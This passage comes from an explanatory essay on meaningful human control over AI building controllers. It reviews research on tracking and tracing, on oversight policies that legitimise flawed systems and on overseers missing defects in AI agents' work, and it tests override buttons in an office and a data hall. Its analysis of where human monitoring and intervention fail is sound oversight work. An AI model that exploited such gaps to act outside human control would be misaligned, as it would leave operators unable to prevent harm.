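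On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. The on-call engineer in the previous section, whose alarm arrived four minutes too late to save the servers, was therefore not morally responsible for saving them, regardless of the terms of her contract. They caution that courts may define responsibility differently.

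### Does the system respond to human reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole system instead of one overseer. They start from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many people demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it, and propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. It has to do so across a range of situations, including ones that haven't occurred. For example, a system tracks whether people are in a hall if it would register the hall as occupied whenever people were there, and only then.

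A good record doesn't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A building's AI controller could learn to cool a hall on weekdays rather than when people are in it, and nobody would notice until a tenant held an event on a Sunday. Engineers can test for this before the AI controls any equipment by changing one fact at a time in the data they give it, such as showing a full hall on a Sunday, and checking whether it calls for cooling.

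Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have, and understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects. This condition can fail even when everyone is competent. A vendor's engineers may know that their software makes bad decisions when a flow meter drifts, but assume that the building's manager deals with such risks. The manager may accept the responsibility but believe that the software checks its own sensors. Then no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

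The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found no consistent set of conditions for human control in the literature, though 17 of its sources mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking. Meeting these conditions also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. An owner who knowingly lets offices overheat to save money has control of the system but is misusing it.

### Can a demand for oversight make things worse?

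*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents on human oversight of software that informs public decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial. It finds that the policies assume people can catch and correct the software's mistakes, which most people can't do. People often accept bad recommendations, and when they override the software, they tend to make the decision worse. Explanations of the software's output can even increase people's trust in wrong advice.

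Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. Officials adopt software they might otherwise reject because they expect a person to catch its errors. Its makers and users can then blame that person when the software fails, while still praising it when it works. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself put the system's error rate at 96%. A vendor is open to the same criticism if it sells an AI controller on the grounds that it outperforms a building's engineers, then presents those engineers as the safeguard.

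Green's evidence on bad overrides applies less well to buildings. Much of it concerns predictions about people, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. When a room gets too hot, engineers can tell within hours that something is wrong, so they have a better chance to learn. Results vary even in Green's field, where staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. But his criticism that overrides legitimise flawed systems does apply to buildings. An owner, tenant or insurer may accept a controller they would otherwise have refused because it has an override, even if that override can't prevent damage at night.

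Green proposes that institutions carry the burden instead. A public agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the software at all, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before adopting it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with the professionals who will do the job, followed by monitoring once the software is in use. A private landlord has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but could still refuse to let an AI controller run the chillers overnight until the night staff pass a realistic test.

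Green would leave a decision mostly to the software if it needs little discretion and the software has proved trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Choosing how many pumps to run is one such decision. Deciding which operating theatres lose their cooling in a heatwave requires weighing patients' needs against each other, so a person should do it.

### A framework for checking oversight

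In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn ideas like these into a template that organisations can fill in. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing an overseer doesn't count as success in itself.

Human control of an AI system can be divided into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, people need the relevant information in time, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, an accurate picture of the situation and the willingness to act. The action must also be feasible, which depends on how much time, effort and money it takes and on whether it addresses the risk.

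The framework also spreads oversight over several layers. In a building, an engineer who overrides a bad setpoint provides real-time oversight. A controls specialist who reviews a month of overrides and retunes the software provides systemic oversight, which prevents future harm. A compliance officer checks that the building meets its legal and contractual duties. These layers can support each other, but a monthly review is too slow to protect a server room in an emergency.

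Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, medical diagnosis and automated insulin delivery. The insulin example is the closest to building control. The software adjusts a diabetic patient's background insulin from glucose readings, often while the patient sleeps, and the patient can suspend it at any time. But suspending it doesn't remove the insulin already in the body, just as stopping an AI controller doesn't cool an overheated room.

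In the hiring example, filling in the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that organisations using it suffer less harm. The team also acknowledges that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

### Do experiments support these criteria?

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closest to testing these conditions. In it, 36 people oversaw AI agents doing coding tasks. The study distinguished how well participants thought they were overseeing the agents, what they did, and whether their oversight was effective. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't produce the piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially.

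A building owner can use the same distinction. Asking engineers whether they feel in control measures their confidence, and override logs record what they do, but only a real or planted fault shows whether their oversight works. Testing is easier for programmers in one respect, because they can usually rerun a test without the risk of overheating a server room.

*Don't blame me* (2026) tested how people feel about their responsibility for a drone crash. Overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This result fits the idea that responsibility depends on knowledge and causal power, but it concerns people's perceptions, not their ability to prevent a crash. It suggests that naming an engineer as responsible won't make her feel responsible if she has no real options.

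### Six questions to ask in a building

The criteria reduce to six questions about a particular person, action and time of day. The table lists evidence that would help answer them.

| Question | Useful evidence | A sign of nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the fault? | unannounced planted faults, including some that trigger no alarm | staff learn of the fault from a tenant |
| Can the person understand it? | the diagnosis the person gives before acting, compared with the planted fault | the person resets the chiller when the sensor is at fault |
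| Can the person reach the control? | night staffing records, entry logs and tests of remote access | the only person with a key is 40 minutes away |
| Can the person act in time? | timed drills at nights and weekends | the response takes longer than the time to harm |
| Does the action change the physical outcome? | temperature, flow or pressure readings after the override | the screen changes but the room keeps warming |
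| Can the person act without fear of blame? | override logs, past disciplinary decisions and confidential interviews | staff wait for permission they don't formally need |

A "no" to any of the first five questions means that the person can't prevent the harm, so owners shouldn't average the answers. If an auditor scored the question about time at zero and the other five at ten, the average would be 8.3 out of 10, but the override would still come too late.

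Two kinds of test are necessary because no single one is both safe and complete. To check whether staff notice and understand a fault, a tester can put false readings on the operator's screen while the plant runs normally and a colleague watches the real plant. That test doesn't measure the plant's response, so staff also have to stop a real chiller, on a cool day with another one ready to take over, and time how long colder water takes to reach the servers. The slowest part of the response comes after the operator clicks the button, so the timing should not stop there.

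The drills should include tired people, such as engineers at the end of a double shift, because they may respond much more slowly than when rested. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can erode an overseer's motivation and attention. Staffing records should show who was reachable and authorised to act on each night, including holidays and sick days, because an average of one engineer per night could include several nights with nobody.

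A log full of overrides doesn't necessarily show that a person has real control. According to Green, some policy guidance treats frequent disagreement with the software as a sign that oversight is meaningful. Suppose an AI controller issues 288 sets of commands a day and one in a thousand is bad, which makes about 105 bad ones a year. If an engineer overrides the controller 100 times a year but only ten of those overrides stop a bad command, the engineer misses about 95 bad commands and interferes with 90 good ones.

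The log records only what the engineer did, so it doesn't show the 95 misses. Checking a random sample of 1,000 commands that the engineer let through would turn up about one miss on average. Planted faults are more informative because the tester already knows the right answer.

Fear of blame is the hardest to measure. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must report each override may leave a bad output alone if they expect trouble justifying the override. But accountability can also make them more attentive, so abolishing reports would go too far. An owner could compare the number of overrides before and after introducing a report form, and find out what happened to the last person who shut something down unnecessarily. If that person lost a bonus, a written promise of support won't reassure the others.

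### The same button in two buildings

Suppose an office and a data hall have the same AI controller and the same override button, which replaces the AI's command within a second. Their warming rates come from the illustrative cases in the section on response times, and the response times below are also assumptions.

In the office, the AI lets the temperature drift upwards on a weekday. An alarm sounds at 26 °C, about 70 minutes before the rooms reach their 27 °C limit. The engineer on site takes 20 minutes to answer the alarm, look at the plant and override the setpoint. Cooler air reaches the rooms 10 minutes later.

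In the data hall, the AI stops the chillers at 2 am. The hall reaches its temperature limit after 6 minutes 40 seconds. An alarm phones a remote operator after one minute, and she needs another seven to wake up, log in and find the problem. She presses the button after eight minutes, and the chillers take 12 more to restart.

| | Office, engineer on site | Data hall, remote operator at night |
|---|---|---|
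| See the fault | yes, at 26 °C | yes, after one minute |
| Understand it | can compare the screen with the room and plant | has only the readings on the screen |
| Reach the control | yes | yes, unless the network is down or a chiller needs a manual reset |
| Act in time | 20 minutes, with 70 available | 8 minutes, with less than 7 available |
| Change the outcome | yes, after 30 minutes | no, cooling returns after 20 minutes |
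| Act without fear of blame | probably, because a mistake costs little | probably for the chillers, less so for switching off servers |

The engineer in the office has real control over the temperature. The data-hall operator can give the same kind of command and responded faster, but her control is only nominal. Training her wouldn't help enough, because the restart alone takes longer than the hall takes to overheat. She may be able to limit the damage but can't prevent the overheating.

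More stored cooling could give her enough time to respond. The 1 MW hall absorbs 400 megajoules before it reaches its limit, but it would have to absorb 1,200 to last the 20 minutes she needs. A tank of chilled water could absorb the other 800. If the water can warm by 6 °C and still cool the servers, the tank has to hold about 32 tonnes, and the pumps and fans have to keep running. A tank of that size would leave no margin if she took longer than 20 minutes, so a careful designer would choose a larger one.

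Whether a person has real control also varies within each building. The office engineer loses control when she goes home at six, unless someone takes over. If the AI raises the data hall's temperature by half a degree over a week, the remote operator has plenty of time to notice and reverse the change. An owner who claims "a human is in control" should therefore say who controls which actions, and during which hours.

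### Approving every action

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that some critics in the weapons debate insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. The equivalent in a building is a person approving every command. This suits rare, irreversible actions that can wait, but not hundreds of routine setpoints a day.

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that merely having an operator in the chain of decisions is too loose a requirement, because operators have limited information and little time and tend to accept what the system proposes. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects even though they weren't passive. Approval provides real control only if the approver has independent evidence and enough time to use it.

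### Supervising by exception

Under supervision by exception, software handles ordinary decisions and refers unusual ones to a person. This uses people's attention well and can improve their decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The software acts if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, restricting people to such a set has made the combined decisions more accurate.

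A building's AI controller could act alone when only one chiller arrangement looks suitable, and refer the choice to an engineer when two do. But the method's stated probability holds only if new conditions resemble the data used to calibrate it. A faulty sensor could also cause errors in the method, as it could in the filter used in the trials with Trane. If engineers are consulted only about unclear cases, the building therefore also needs independent alarms and someone to receive them.

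Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, combine these approaches according to risk. AI would make low-risk decisions by itself and medium-risk ones under supervision, while people would make the final decision on high-risk ones. Liu and Xu add that a human decision must change the result. Dividing decisions by risk is a sensible way to allocate attention, but it doesn't cover high-risk decisions that must be made faster than people can make them, such as how to restore a data hall's cooling within seven minutes.

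### Do limits set beforehand count as human control?

People can control fast decisions mainly by setting limits in advance, such as a rule that at least one chiller must always run. Calling this human control may seem odd, because nobody is watching when the rule takes effect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control a system without being close to it in space or time. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, on their theory, control depends less on operating a system directly than on how well its behaviour follows the controller's reasons. A manager who wants the servers to stay cool, and sets a rule that keeps them cool while she sleeps, has control in this sense. She can also be responsible for the result, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink earlier.

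The manager also does well on the six questions. She can study the plant in the afternoon, consult the vendor and test the rule before relying on it. Unlike the night operator's decision, hers takes effect before the chiller stops.

The best objection is that a limit can't respond to a reason nobody foresaw. Suppose a manager sets the software to let rooms in a building reach 27 °C, which is reasonable for offices. Two years later, a tenant turns one room into a store for medicines that must stay below 25 °C. The software still keeps the room within the limit, but the limit no longer reflects what people in the building need. If the manager has left and her successor doesn't know the limit exists, tracing also fails, because nobody understands the arrangement and accepts responsibility for it.

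Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that commanders who follow the proper procedures before launching an autonomous weapon may still lack control of it, because they may not understand what it can do or may not feel that its actions are their own. A building manager who accepts a vendor's default limits without reading them is in a similar position.

Limits set beforehand can therefore count as human control, but only if the person who sets them understands their physical effects and the limits hold even when the AI is wrong. A named person must also review them whenever the building's use or equipment changes, and someone must be able to stop the AI for reasons the limits don't cover. If a hazard of that kind leaves too little time to step in, as it would in the data hall, nobody has real control over it, and the owner has to rely on automatic protection or accept the risk.

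These conditions also determine who has control. In the data hall, the manager who sets and tests the rule about the last chiller controls whether the AI can switch off the cooling at night. The remote operator doesn't, even though she has the override button. Her job description should say that she reports faults and limits damage, and the manager's should say who is responsible for the rule.
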